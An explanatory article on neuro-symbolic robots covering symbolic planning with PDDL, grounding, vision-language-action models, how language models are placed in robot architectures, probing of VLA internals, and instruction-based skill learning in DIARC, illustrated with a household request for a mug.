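# Neuro-symbolic robots that learn from instructions and reason about ethics in open environments

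## What is a neuro-symbolic robot, and why combine two kinds of AI?

A neuro-symbolic robot runs software that combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or planners. The term "neuro-symbolic" also covers systems without a body that combine the two. The networks usually handle vision and language, and often arm movements. The symbolic part holds a written description of the robot's surroundings, searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and can test that sequence against rules before the robot moves. The main rival design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a single neural network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements with no written plan in between.

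*Neuro-Symbolic Robotics*, by Ugur, Ahmetoglu and colleagues, sorts existing systems by how they connect neural networks and symbolic reasoning. In "intertwined" systems, neural networks produce the symbols, rules or programs that the planner uses. In "coupled" systems, the neural and symbolic parts run side by side, sometimes with one supporting the other. In "translation" systems, engineers convert a network into symbols or symbols into a network. The remaining systems in the survey lack a symbolic engine or learn without neural networks.

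### A request for a mug

Ana is having breakfast in a shared kitchen and tells a household robot, "Hand me the mug." Three mugs stand on the counter. One is clean and communal, one has yesterday's coffee in it, and one is clean but belongs to Ana's flatmate, Ben.

Most people would pass Ana the clean communal mug without thinking, but the request is hard for a robot. Ana says "the mug" as if there were only one, so her words alone do not settle which object she means. The kitchen may also differ from the robot's description of it. For example, the clean mug may now be behind the kettle or stuck to a tray. Ana also has not mentioned that drinks go in clean mugs, or that Ben's things are for Ben to use. These are norms, shared expectations about what people must, may or must not do in a context, and people seldom state them.

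Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) use a similar scene in *Where Norms and References Collide* to introduce a test of language models, neural networks that are trained on text and can interpret and produce language and code. Someone asks for a mug when one is clean and two hold leftover coffee. They point out that if the people in the kitchen were cleaning up after an event, the same sentence would more likely refer to the dirty mugs. The right object therefore depends on the task as well as the words.

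Abrams and colleagues also tested how far people agree about such cases. They gave 210 participants short written scenes and asked which object the speaker meant, allowing more than one answer. In scenes about serving food or drink, 58.6% of answers named only the object that the cleanliness norm picks out, 33.1% named it along with others, and 8.3% left it out. These figures somewhat overstate support for the norm, because the researchers kept only the 51 of their 120 original scenes in which the expected object won or tied the vote. A robot may therefore be right to hesitate over the mugs and ask Ana.

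### Predicates, operators and a plan worked by hand

The symbolic half of the robot needs a description of the kitchen that a program can search. It consists of predicates, statements about objects that are true or false in a given state. With names for the three mugs, the robot's description might be:

```
on(mug1, counter)    clean(mug1)
on(mug2, counter)    dirty(mug2)
on(mug3, counter)    clean(mug3)    belongs-to(mug3, ben)
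hand-empty           near(robot, ana)
```

An operator is a symbolic description of an action: what must be true before it (the preconditions) and what becomes true after it (the effects). Most planners read operators in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which is the standard language for writing down operators, states and goals. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, describe its two parts. A domain file lists the types of object, the predicates and the available actions, and a task file gives the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. In PDDL, a simple operator for picking something up looks like this, where ?o stands for any object and ?s for the surface under it:

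```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?o ?s)
  :precondition (and (on ?o ?s) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?o)
               (not (on ?o ?s))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

The robot can pick up an object if the object is on the surface and the robot's hand is empty. Afterwards, the robot is holding the object, the object is no longer on the surface, and the hand is no longer empty. A second operator, hand-over(?o, ?p), describes handing object ?o to person ?p. Its preconditions are holding(?o) and near(robot, ?p). It adds has(?p, ?o) and hand-empty and deletes holding(?o).

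A symbolic planner is a program that searches for a sequence of operators leading from the current state to a goal. Suppose the goal is has(ana, mug1). That fact is missing from the starting state, and the only operator that adds it is hand-over(mug1, ana). The robot is already near Ana, but holding(mug1) is false, so the planner looks for an operator that would make it true and finds pick-up(mug1, counter). Both preconditions of that action hold at the start. The plan is therefore:

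1. pick-up(mug1, counter), which deletes on(mug1, counter) and hand-empty and adds holding(mug1).
2. hand-over(mug1, ana), which deletes holding(mug1) and adds has(ana, mug1) and hand-empty.

In the notation of *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026), an action *a* is applicable in a state *s* when pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, meaning that every precondition is among the facts of the state. The action produces the next state, (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*), by removing the facts in del(*a*) and then adding those in add(*a*). All other facts stay the same, so the plan doesn't need a line about the other two mugs.

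The planner would have produced the same two steps for the dirty mug or for Ben's, because neither operator uses the facts about dirt and ownership in the description. A designer could add clean(?o) to the preconditions of pick-up, but then the robot could never carry a dirty mug to the sink. The usual alternative is to keep the norms separate from the operators and check each plan against them. The norms can be written in deontic logic, for example, which has symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition. Choosing mug1 is a separate task, and in most recent systems a language model does at least part of it.

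### From symbols to the kitchen

A plan is a list of symbols, so to carry out a step such as pick-up(mug1, counter), the robot needs a skill. A skill is a learned or programmed controller that physically performs one operator. The skill for pick-up has to find a grasp, close the fingers and lift. It can fail even when every precondition holds. For example, the mug may be wet and slip, and then holding(mug1) is false when it should be true according to the plan.

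The symbols also need grounding, which means linking each symbol or word to something the robot senses or does. The software has to determine, for example, that a certain patch of the camera image is mug1 and that clean(mug1) is true. Neural networks now do most of this grounding, and their answers are uncertain. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) describes the process for a factory robot that fastens screws. The paper is a proposal from the engineering company Bosch and contains no experiment. In its example, a vision-language model identifies a screw with confidence 0.93 and estimates its thread size as M3 with confidence 0.70. The thread size of the hole comes from the design files, so it has confidence 1.00. A planner can then avoid acting on a fact that is too uncertain, and it looks up the tightening limit, 0.6 newton metres, in a table instead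 of relying on the network's estimate.

The planner does not catch errors in grounding. For simulated household tasks, Albinhassan and colleagues' system produces plans that obey the symbolic model by construction. They note that this guarantee carries over to the environment only if the model is correct and the system has matched its symbols to the right objects. In their tests, most of the remaining failures came from building the description, and few came from planning. In Ana's kitchen, if the network overlooks the coffee at the bottom of mug2 and records the mug as clean, the planner can produce a valid plan that delivers a dirty mug.

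Another difficulty is that classical planning normally assumes a closed world, where any object missing from the description does not exist and any fact missing from it is false. This works for a chessboard, but a home is an open world, which can contain objects, events or rules missing from the robot's model. The dishwasher may hold a fourth mug, a visitor may put a handbag on the counter, and Ben may announce that from now on anyone can use the third mug. A change that the model does not cover is called a novelty. Sridharan, in *Toward An Architecture for Robots in the Era of Foundation Models*, argues that in such conditions a robot often cannot know the best decision, and that probabilities do not always describe the uncertainty well, because nobody can list the possible situations in advance.

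### What each half does well, and how it fails

Neural networks are good at the parts of the mug request that are hard to define. They can recognise a mug from an odd angle, interpret phrases like "that cup thing over there", and supply background knowledge that no engineer has to enter by hand, such as that people drink coffee from mugs. They learn all this from data, and they tend to fail in situations the data don't cover.

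That failure can be surprisingly large. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLAs on manipulation tasks for which they had received no specific training. The models scored 22.3% on average, with 32.9% on tasks that resembled the training data and 7.2% on tasks that departed from it. One model, SimpleVLA-RL, scored 8.0%, despite a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, a widely used set of manipulation tasks. New combinations of familiar elements were especially hard, and 9 of the 12 models scored zero when such tasks also lay outside the training distribution.

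These numbers come from particular models with particular training, and more data can change them a great deal. When Xiao and colleagues gave one of the VLAs, π0.5, extra training aimed at its weak points, its score on held-out scenarios rose by 72.4 points. The electronics company Xiaomi (2026) trained a robot model on more than 100,000 hours of recorded manipulation in over 1,700 settings. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*, success in unfamiliar environments rose from about 25% to 75% as the training data grew.

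The other weakness of a purely neural robot is harder to fix with more training data. A VLA trained in thousands of kitchens may well leave Ben's mug alone, but it contains no line that an engineer can read to check this, or edit when Ben changes his mind. Wickramarachchi and colleagues' main criticism of VLAs is that they offer few ways to state what a robot must not do or to check afterwards that it complied.

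Symbolic systems have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They describe the world explicitly, so a person can read and correct the description, and a rule about Ben's mug can be written as a line of text. They can also chain many steps together and track how each one changes the state. However, Meli, Sridharan and colleagues (2025), in *Merging symbolic and data-driven AI for robot autonomy*, note that symbolic methods tend to need extensive prior knowledge of the robot and its surroundings, and that they require a lot of computation at the level of detail needed for physical contact. Ugur and colleagues add that a logically correct plan can still fail because the symbols are too coarse. For example, the predicate clean(mug1) must be either true or false, even if the mug has a faint tea stain.

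Combining the two kinds of AI can reduce how much people have to write by hand. In one system that Ugur and colleagues review, a robot acted on objects on a table while a network learned to predict the results. The network's predictions had to pass through a layer of binary units, so it sorted the objects into discrete categories, which turned out to correspond to properties such as "rollable" and "insertable". Another program converted the categories into operators, which an ordinary planner used to build towers. The first version handled only single objects and pairs, but later work extended it to larger groups.

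Sridharan wants robots to reason with explicit knowledge, but objects that many neuro-symbolic methods fix one narrow way of representing the world in advance and then use logic only to constrain a network. Sridharan favours robot software with several kinds of representation and reasoning, in which deep networks are one tool among many. As evidence, Sridharan's essay cites work on agents that cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. In that work, logical reasoning combined with small, quickly learned decision trees outperformed leading methods while using 5,000 training examples instead of several hundred thousand.

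### A short history

The first robots in this line of research were almost entirely symbolic. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed one of them, Shakey, from 1966 to 1972. The Computer History Museum's *Shakey* describes it as the first mobile robot to reason about its actions. It moved through a few rooms of blocks and ramps while large computers elsewhere did the processing and sent it commands by radio. When told to "push the block off the platform", Shakey could look for the platform, find a ramp, push it into place, roll up it and push the block off.

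Its planner, STRIPS, introduced the kind of operator shown above. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described each operator by a name, its preconditions, and lists of facts to add and delete. It also kept the operator, which exists only during planning, separate from the routine that moves the robot, much as later researchers separate operators from skills. The lists addressed the frame problem, which is how to represent what an action leaves unchanged. An earlier system needed special axioms for this, for instance that objects stay put when the robot drives to another room. STRIPS listed only the changes and assumed that all other facts persisted.

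In the decades that followed, some researchers built cognitive architectures, fixed software frameworks that connect perception, memory, reasoning, language and action. Soar is one of the best known. The Human-Robot Interaction Lab at Tufts University develops another, DIARC, for robots that people instruct by speech. With such frameworks, people could add skills and knowledge to a robot piece by piece, but they still had to supply much of the knowledge themselves.

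In 2022, researchers began using language models for part of that work. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes two influential early systems. SayCan based each step of a plan on what the robot could do with the objects around it, so that a vague sub-goal led to a concrete one. Code as Policies used a language model to write short programs for the robot, which a person could read, test and change. Other researchers used language models to translate instructions into PDDL, then used a planner to search for a plan.

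VLAs went further and removed the written plan. An early one was RT-2, which later work such as *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) dates to November 2023. It was meant to apply knowledge from the web to robot control. By 2026 companies were sending such robots into ordinary homes. The robotics company Figure reported that a humanoid running its Helix 2.5 network tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that were not in its training data. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that, in a controlled comparison, training on recordings of human behaviour raised the share of whole tasks completed from 9% to 56%.

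### Why the date of an experiment matters

The strongest language models of 2026 are far more capable than those used in many published robot experiments, including at planning. In a paper updated in 2026, Corrêa and colleagues gave several generations of models 360 newly generated planning tasks in PDDL and checked every plan with a separate program. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

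An experiment from 2023 in which a language model planned badly is therefore good evidence about that model, but only weak evidence about language models in general. Similarly, when a hybrid robot beat a purely neural one, part of its lead may have come from the neural robot using an older model. Models newer than any in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison were in use by the end of 2026.

The result weakens one traditional argument for hybrids, that language models cannot plan, but other arguments remain. A language model can still return an invalid plan, which is why Corrêa and colleagues had to check each one. It also needs a large cluster of processors, while a classical planner typically finishes within seconds on a single core. Their tasks also came with a complete and correct PDDL description of the world, whereas a robot in Ana's kitchen has to build that description from camera and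 microphone input.

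## Where in the robot's software does the language model go?

When Ana says "Hand me the mug", the robot's software has to turn the sound into text, interpret the request, find the object she means, choose a sequence of actions and move the arm. Engineers can use a language model for one of these jobs or for nearly all of them. *On Evaluating LLM Integration into Robotic Architectures* (Sarathy, Fawn and colleagues, 2025) describes four arrangements, ordered by how much of the existing software the language model replaces.

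### Four arrangements and their guarantees

The choice matters partly because older components often have formal guarantees, which are properties engineers can prove from the program's design. A deterministic parser always returns the same structure for the same sentence in the same context. Most classical planners are sound, meaning every plan they return is valid in the symbolic model, and complete, meaning they find a plan if one exists. A language model works with probabilities and is neither sound nor complete.

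| Arrangement | Job of the language model | Gain | Effect on formal guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Rewrites free speech as simple English for the existing parser | Handles messier speech, with no change to the other software | Existing guarantees remain |
| Component | Replaces one or more parts, such as the parser or the planner | Better performance at that job | Guarantees about that part may fail: a new planner may miss plans that the old one found |
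| Whole language system | Turns speech into goals or actions for the other components | Full use of the model's language ability | The same instruction in the same context may lead to a different plan |
| End-to-end | Does everything between sensing and movement | Also supplies common-sense reasoning | None remain |

The translator's guarantees cover only the simplified sentence, so it may be less safe than it looks. If the language model rewrites "the mug" as "the jug", the parser will correctly analyse a request that Ana never made. The built-in grammar still limits what people can ask for.

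In Sarathy and colleagues' end-to-end arrangement, at the other end of the table, the language model has to receive sensor data in a form it can process and return commands that the motors can carry out. They warn that large data streams may overwhelm it. In a vision-language-action model (VLA), the same network also handles perception and movement.

*Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts robot systems by whether language is used to judge the state of the world, to steer a learned controller, to plan and reason, or as one input to a VLA. That scheme is useful for comparing learning methods, but the four arrangements are better for seeing which parts of a robot an engineer can still inspect.

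### One messy request, two routes

Sarathy and colleagues give an example of the speech a robot must handle: "Can you… um please get mug, no, I mean class… on that table." The speaker phrases a command as a question, hesitates, drops an article and corrects a mistake. The speech recogniser also turned "glass" into "class".

To act on this, the robot needs three pieces of information. The intent is what the speaker wants the listener to do with the message, such as carry out an instruction or remember a statement. The new information is the action or fact itself. The presupposed references are the things the speaker assumes the listener can already identify. For "put the red cup on the table", the new information is puton(VAR0, VAR1), and the references include cup(VAR0), red(VAR0) and table(VAR1). VAR0 and VAR1 stand for the cup and table until the robot finds them.

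In the same notation, a correct structure for the messy request might be:

```
intent:           INSTRUCT
new information:  pickup(VAR0)
references:       glass(VAR0)  table(VAR1)  on(VAR0, VAR1)
                  ACTIVATED(VAR1)
```

The last marker comes from the word "that" and is a linguist's label for something already in the listener's short-term memory. The name `pickup` must exactly match the name of a function in the robot's software, whether the speaker says "get", "grab" or "fetch".

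On the translator route, the language model might rewrite the request as "Pick up the glass on that table." A symbolic parser then builds the structure, using a grammar that lists each word with the kinds of word it can combine with. An engineer can follow every step. But if the language model writes "Fetch the glass from that table" and the grammar lacks "fetch", the parser returns nothing.

On the parser route, the language model writes the structure itself in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. It can connect "fetch" with pickup without a grammar entry. It can also name a function that the robot does not have, or mix up the placeholders. If it wrote pickup(VAR1), for example, the robot would try to lift the table. An engineer can read the finished structure but not the steps that led to it.

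### How well each route worked

Sarathy and colleagues expected the translator to do at least as well as the parser, since language models are good at translation. In that case, they would still have preferred the parser for robots that people need to trust, because its grammar can be inspected.

To find out, they used templates to produce 300 simple commands and statements for a Fetch robot, such as "put the mug left of the banana". The existing parser in DIARC, the Tufts architecture, supplied the correct structures. They then used GPT-4 to help produce variations in eight styles: polite and indirect, casual, non-native, reworded with synonyms, garbled by speech recognition, hesitant, self-correcting, and unchanged. For the garbled style, they converted text to audio and back. With ten variations in each style, they had over 22,000 training items after removing duplicates.

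They fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Llama-2, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, for each route. Some versions received a list of the robot's actions and properties in the prompt. One test set had 2,000 new variations built from familiar actions, and a second had 2,000 with actions and properties absent from the training data. The table shows the results for the larger model with the list.

| Correct result (7-billion model, with list) | Parser, familiar | Translator, familiar | Parser, new | Translator, new |
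|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in a usable form | 99.9% | 74.2% | 100% | 35.1% |
| Intent | 99.4% | 73.6% | 95.8% | 35.0% |
| Name of the action | 97.8% | 72.7% | 22.9% | 0% |
| Placeholders matched to the right things | 94.3% | 70.4% | 2.8% | 0% |

The expectation was wrong. On familiar actions, the symbolic parser parsed only 55–74% of the four translators' output, while the best language-model parser named the action correctly in about 98% of cases. Most of the best translator's errors were sentences that did not parse. If the percentages count all test items, as the closeness of the rows suggests, then about 98% of the sentences that did parse named the right action. A failed parse is one of the less dangerous errors, because the software can detect it and the robot can ask Ana to rephrase.

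The parser approach also had weaknesses. The smaller model produced valid JSON only 38% of the time when given the list. Every model also matched placeholders somewhat less reliably when requests were polite and indirect, as many requests are.

On new actions, both routes largely failed. The best parser named the right action in about 23% of cases, the other three did so in less than 2%, and the translators never did. The translators' errors were also harder to detect than before. One translator produced sentences that parsed in 53% of cases, and all of those sentences led to the wrong action. The model probably replaced the unfamiliar verb with one from its training data, in which case a robot could carry out the wrong action with no sign of an error.

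Sarathy and colleagues found that listing the robot's actions in the prompt had no benefit when averaged over all their measures. But for the larger parser, the list raised the share of new actions named correctly from 1.7% to 22.9%, although the parser still seldom got the whole structure right.

### Using an action the robot has only just learned

These failures matter most for robots that keep learning. Suppose Ana teaches the robot to decant coffee into a flask on Monday, and its software stores a new function, decant. On Tuesday she asks for it in passing, with an "um" in her request. Either engineers have to retrain the language model after every lesson, or the model has to learn the new function's name from its prompt.

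Sarathy and colleagues mention two possible remedies they did not test. One is constrained decoding, which blocks any output outside an approved set, such as the names of the robot's functions. The other is to have the software look up relevant actions and include them in each request.

Google's SayCan had used a method related to constrained decoding three years earlier. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". The language model did not write a plan freely. For each skill on the list, it gave a probability that the description was a sensible next step. A separately trained network estimated the probability that the skill would succeed in the current situation. SayCan multiplied the two and carried out the skill with the highest product:

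p(skill advances the instruction) ∝ p(skill succeeds | state) × p(description | instruction)

Suppose someone has spilled a drink. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, because no sponge is in view, so the product is 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, for a product of 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. SayCan then adds the completed step to the prompt and scores the list again, repeating this until "done" has the highest score.

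Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills, it chose a correct sequence for 84% of them and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, it chose a correct sequence for 81% and carried out 60%. Without the feasibility estimates, it chose a correct sequence for 67% in the mock kitchen. The language model caused 65% of the errors, for example by stopping after bringing one of two objects, and it struggled with requests like "a snack that isn't an apple".

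The researchers later added skills for opening and closing drawers. They added the skills' descriptions to the list, supplied the feasibility estimates and put an example in the prompt, but did not retrain the language model. SayCan planned all 21 test requests correctly, but the robot completed only 33% of them because the drawer skills often failed. The test was small, but it suggests that a large model can use a new action when the software restricts its choice to a list. SayCan's model had 540 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for the larger Llama-2.

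More recent models also do much better with names given in a prompt. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models from 2025 a PDDL domain file, a list of objects and a goal in everyday English. People who had never used PDDL and had not seen the domain files wrote more than half of the 90 goals. Four of the eight domains imitated video games and were made for such testing. Without fine-tuning, the models answered correctly in 92–96% of cases, and only one response in the experiment had invalid syntax.

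Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available predicates, and the right response was to say so. Each model made two to four mistakes on these goals by writing one anyway. In Ana's kitchen, this could happen if she asked for a mug that isn't too hot and the robot had no predicate for temperature. A language model might write has(ana, mug1) and leave out the condition, and the planner could not detect the omission.

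Balyo and colleagues tested the models on typed goals for software testing, so their result does not show how these models cope with hesitations and misheard words. But it undercuts a prediction by Sarathy and colleagues, who saw no reason to expect larger models to behave differently. Speed is still a problem, because a person who asks a robot for a mug could face a long pause. Sarathy and colleagues left out GPT-4 because it was far slower than their small models, and average response times in Balyo and colleagues' test ranged from 1.6 seconds for GPT-4.1 to 15.8 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

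### Writing the problem and leaving the plan to a planner

Many hybrids use a language model to describe the task and a symbolic planner to solve it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, introduced an influential version. A human expert first writes the PDDL domain file. Then:

1. The language model receives a description of the task in English, together with one example of a description and its PDDL file.
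2. It writes the problem file, which is another name for PDDL's task file.
3. A classical planner searches for a plan.
4. The language model puts the plan into English, or the robot carries it out.

With the example from step 1 in the prompt, GPT-4 wrote a file that the planner could solve. Without it, GPT-4 described a stack of five blocks using a made-up predicate, (empty), instead of the domain's (arm-empty), and left out the fact that the bottom block was on the table. The syntax looked right, but the planner needs both facts, in the domain's vocabulary, to work out which actions are possible.

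Liu and colleagues compared this method with GPT-4 planning on its own, using 20 tasks in each of seven domains. The table shows the share of tasks with a correct plan, whether or not it was the shortest. GPT-4 had an example to work from in both cases.

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Stacking blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
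| Moving objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building towers | 0% | 20% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |

They also had a home robot put a mustard bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can. In GPT-4's own plan, the robot took the bottle to the pantry and then went back for the can, at a travel cost of 31. The planner found a route where the robot dealt with the can on the way, at a travel cost of 22.

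These numbers are out of date as a comparison with language models. In a more recent test, described above, Corrêa and colleagues found that leading models planned about as well as a classical planner. The method still has the advantage that people can read the problem file and that the plan follows from it by valid steps.

Most of LLM+P's failures came from errors in the problem file. In the floor-tile domain, GPT-4 left out some of the facts about which tiles were next to each other, so the robots had no route between those tiles and the planner found no solution. An error like this stops the robot before it moves. A file that has a solution but describes the wrong task is worse, because the robot then carries out the resulting plan.

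Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, measured how often files pass automatic checks without matching the intended task. Their software checked that each file was readable, used only the domain's vocabulary, had a solution, and led to a plan that a separate validator accepted. A language model also judged whether the file matched the English text. If a check failed, the model that wrote the file received feedback and tried again, up to three attempts in all. The researchers then compared the final file with a reference file.

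The strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now make few mistakes on classical tasks. Their files passed all the checks in 93–100% of cases, and in the domains where a program could compare meanings, 93–100% of the files were equivalent to the reference. With PDDL 2.1, a version of the language that adds time and numerical quantities, the files still passed the checks in 93–100% of cases, but only 7–25% matched the reference.

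Some of those mismatches may be harmless, because a task can have more than one faithful encoding, and Rosa and colleagues required the same encoding apart from object names. Other differences would change what the robot does. Common errors included incomplete starting values and a missing or incorrect statement of what the planner should minimise, such as time or fuel.

The language-model judge was a weak safeguard. In the main experiments, which used the small model GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The judge accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful files and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. The plan validator cannot catch these errors, because it checks the plan against the generated file and not against what the person meant.

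The choice of formal language also affects the error rate. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) reports that when language models translated complex scheduling tasks into PDDL 2.1, 94% of the files lacked some dependency between steps and 99.5% had incomplete goals. When the models wrote the same kind of task for the constraint solver CP-SAT, fewer than 6% of the outputs had any errors. PDDL requires the writer to spell out every predicate, effect and goal condition, and a mistake can occur in any of them.

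### Reading symbols from inside a VLA

A VLA produces no problem file for anyone to check, but its internal activity may contain information that corresponds to predicates. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to extract this information from OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and sent the results to DIARC.

They used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers trained on the activity of a network that itself stays unchanged. At each moment, a layer of OpenVLA's language network produces a list **h** of 4,096 numbers. The probe computes

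**ŷ** = σ(**Wh** + **b**)

where training sets the weights **W** and **b**, and σ squeezes each result into a value between 0 and 1. Each value in **ŷ** is an estimate for one statement, such as on(bowl1, plate1). Lu and colleagues trained two probes for each of 33 layers, one for the state of the objects and one for the state of the action, such as whether the gripper was holding a bowl. That made 66 probes. The simulator supplied the true answers.

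Most probes were over 90% accurate, though those on the first layer did clearly worse. The researchers had expected early layers to represent objects best and later layers to represent actions best, but they found no such pattern.

In the combined system, a user picks a command in DIARC, OpenVLA moves the simulated arm, and the probes send DIARC an updated list of predicates as the arm moves. DIARC could use the list to detect contradictions, such as a bowl listed as both on the plate and inside the drawer. So far the system only monitors. Lu and colleagues leave it to future work to have DIARC intervene when something goes wrong.

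The accuracy figures are easy to overrate. The data came from ten simulated tasks that all involved moving a black bowl to a plate, with the other objects in the same places each time. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this made high accuracy much easier to achieve. They removed statements true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames, but a probe that always output "false" would still score 95% on a statement that was true in 5% of them. They also recorded only successful attempts, five for each task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probes stay accurate when the robot drops the bowl, which is when a monitor would be most useful.

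*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a small network that reads a VLA's internal features at every step and keeps a memory of earlier ones. The network scores how likely the robot's attempt is to fail and sorts the failure into one of ten types.

A probe can also decode a predicate from a layer even when the VLA does not use that predicate to choose its next movement. Correcting the predicate would then not affect the movement. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) study the link between representation and movement in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*. They show that linear probes can recover how a physical quantity will change under a proposed series of movements, and they derive conditions under which adjusting the parameters that determine a VLA's movements shifts the expected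 value of that quantity steadily in one direction.

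## How does a robot learn a new task from spoken instructions?

When Ana teaches the robot to decant coffee into a flask, she expects it to be able to do it from then on. Learning a lasting new action, concept or rule from what a person says, often in one exchange, is called instruction-based learning. Two long-running research programmes differ in what the robot stores. In DIARC, the Tufts architecture, it usually stores the steps that a person dictates, whereas in Soar it usually stores a goal and works out the steps itself.

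### DIARC and its action scripts

DIARC's components run in parallel, each at its own speed, as Scheutz, Williams and colleagues explain in *An Overview of the Distributed Integrated Cognition Affect and Reflection DIARC Architecture*. Separate components recognise speech, parse sentences, process camera images and move the robot's body. Each can store knowledge in its own format and learn by its own method, such as a neural network, but they exchange messages as logical expressions such as on(mug1, counter). In Soar, which is more centralised, a core set of if-then rules acts on a shared working memory in a repeating cycle.

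Each DIARC component advertises what it can do. The vision component might advertise checks such as mug(X) or red(X), and the component that controls the arm might advertise grasping an object. Built-in abilities like grasping are primitive actions. An action script is a stored sequence of primitive actions and other scripts, and it can include loops and conditions.

Actions in DIARC have preconditions and effects (called post-conditions), like the operators in a planner. They also have operating conditions, which must stay true while the action runs. For example, a robot carrying a mug to Ana must keep holding the mug.

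Before an action starts, the Goal Manager, which supervises actions, checks that the action is not forbidden and that its preconditions hold. It cancels the action if an operating condition fails while the action is running. When the action ends, it checks the post-conditions, using the robot's sensors where possible and otherwise the robot's stored record of the world. If that record is wrong, the robot may treat a failed action as a success.

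### Learning an unknown word

*Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture* (Scheutz, Krause and colleagues, 2017) shows how DIARC learns from a single explanation. In one demonstration, a person asks a robot to pick up a knife by the handle, but the robot does not know the word "handle".

1. The speech recogniser compares the sound with the words it has stored and finds no close match. It saves the recording and labels it UT1, for "unknown token 1".
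2. The parser receives "Pick up the knife by the UT1". A noun has to follow "the", so the parser adds UT1 to its dictionary as a noun. It then produces pickUp(self, partOf(UT1, knife)).
3. The vision component has no way to detect a UT1, so the search fails and so does the action. The robot asks what a handle is. It cannot pronounce the word, so it plays back the recording of the person's voice.
4. The person replies, "The orange part of the knife is the handle." DIARC stores this as looksLike(UT1, partOf(orange, knife)). The vision component can already detect knives, orange areas and parts of objects, so it links UT1 to that combination.
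5. The person repeats the request. The vision component finds the orange part, a neural network scores possible grasps, and the robot picks up the knife by its handle.

The robot has learned what this knife's handle looks like, but not what handles are in general. Scheutz and colleagues note that one example cannot show which features matter. The robot would need another explanation for a knife with a black handle.

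### A short lesson and the script it produces

A person can also teach an action directly. In a second demonstration, a person teaches a robot to squat, and the robot answers "OK" after each sentence. The table shows what DIARC does with each sentence.

| The person says | DIARC's response |
|---|---|
| "I will teach you how to do a squat." | Starts a new script, UT0, with one argument: the actor, a |
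| "Raise your hands." | Adds `raise-hand(a, all)` |
| "Crouch." | Adds `crouch(a)` |
| "Stand up." | Adds `stand-up(a)` |
| "Lower your hands." | Adds `lower-hand(a, all)` |
| "That is how you do a squat." | Ends the script and stores it under the new word |

When the person then says "Do a squat", the robot retrieves the script and carries out the four steps. The argument "all" comes from the plural "hands". A script for emptying a box would also have an argument for the object, so the robot could use the script with other boxes.

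The new word has an entry in the parser's dictionary as soon as the lesson ends, so DIARC avoids the trouble fine-tuned language models had with the names of new actions. However, the person has to use sentence patterns that DIARC's grammar covers.

Scheutz and colleagues report that both robots succeeded nearly 100% of the time when someone repeated the request after the lesson. They don't give the number of attempts and didn't test a wide range of lessons. They argue that testing random definitions would be like testing a correct multiplication program on random numbers. That argument is sound for the step that assembles a script but weaker for hearing, seeing and grasping. They accept that a new skill is only as reliable as the abilities it uses.

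A lesson adds knowledge without changing what is already stored, so one robot can pass it on to others that run DIARC. The receiving robot may not be able to use it. For example, a robot without legs can store the squat script but cannot squat. Scheutz and colleagues leave open how to prevent contradictions when the receiving robot already has different knowledge.

### Changing a skill after the lesson

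People leave things out when they teach, and their needs change. In *Enabling Fast Instruction-Based Modification of Learned Robot Skills*, Frasca, Oosterveld and colleagues (2021) added insert, delete and replace edits to DIARC. Each can apply to a step in a script or to one of its conditions. They demonstrated the edits on a PR2 robot and a small humanoid called Nao.

| Problem | What the person tells the robot | Effect on the script |
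|---|---|---|
| The robot passes a knife straight ahead, out of the person's reach | Move it toward me, not forward | Replaces one step |
| The robot finishes a squat with its arms still raised | Lower your arms after standing up | Inserts one step |
| The robot does not know how to "show" a knife | Showing is like passing, without letting go | Copies the "pass" script and deletes its last step |
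| The robot picks up a knife but refuses to hand it over, because it has no record of holding it | After picking something up, you are holding it | Adds the post-condition holding(robot, object) |

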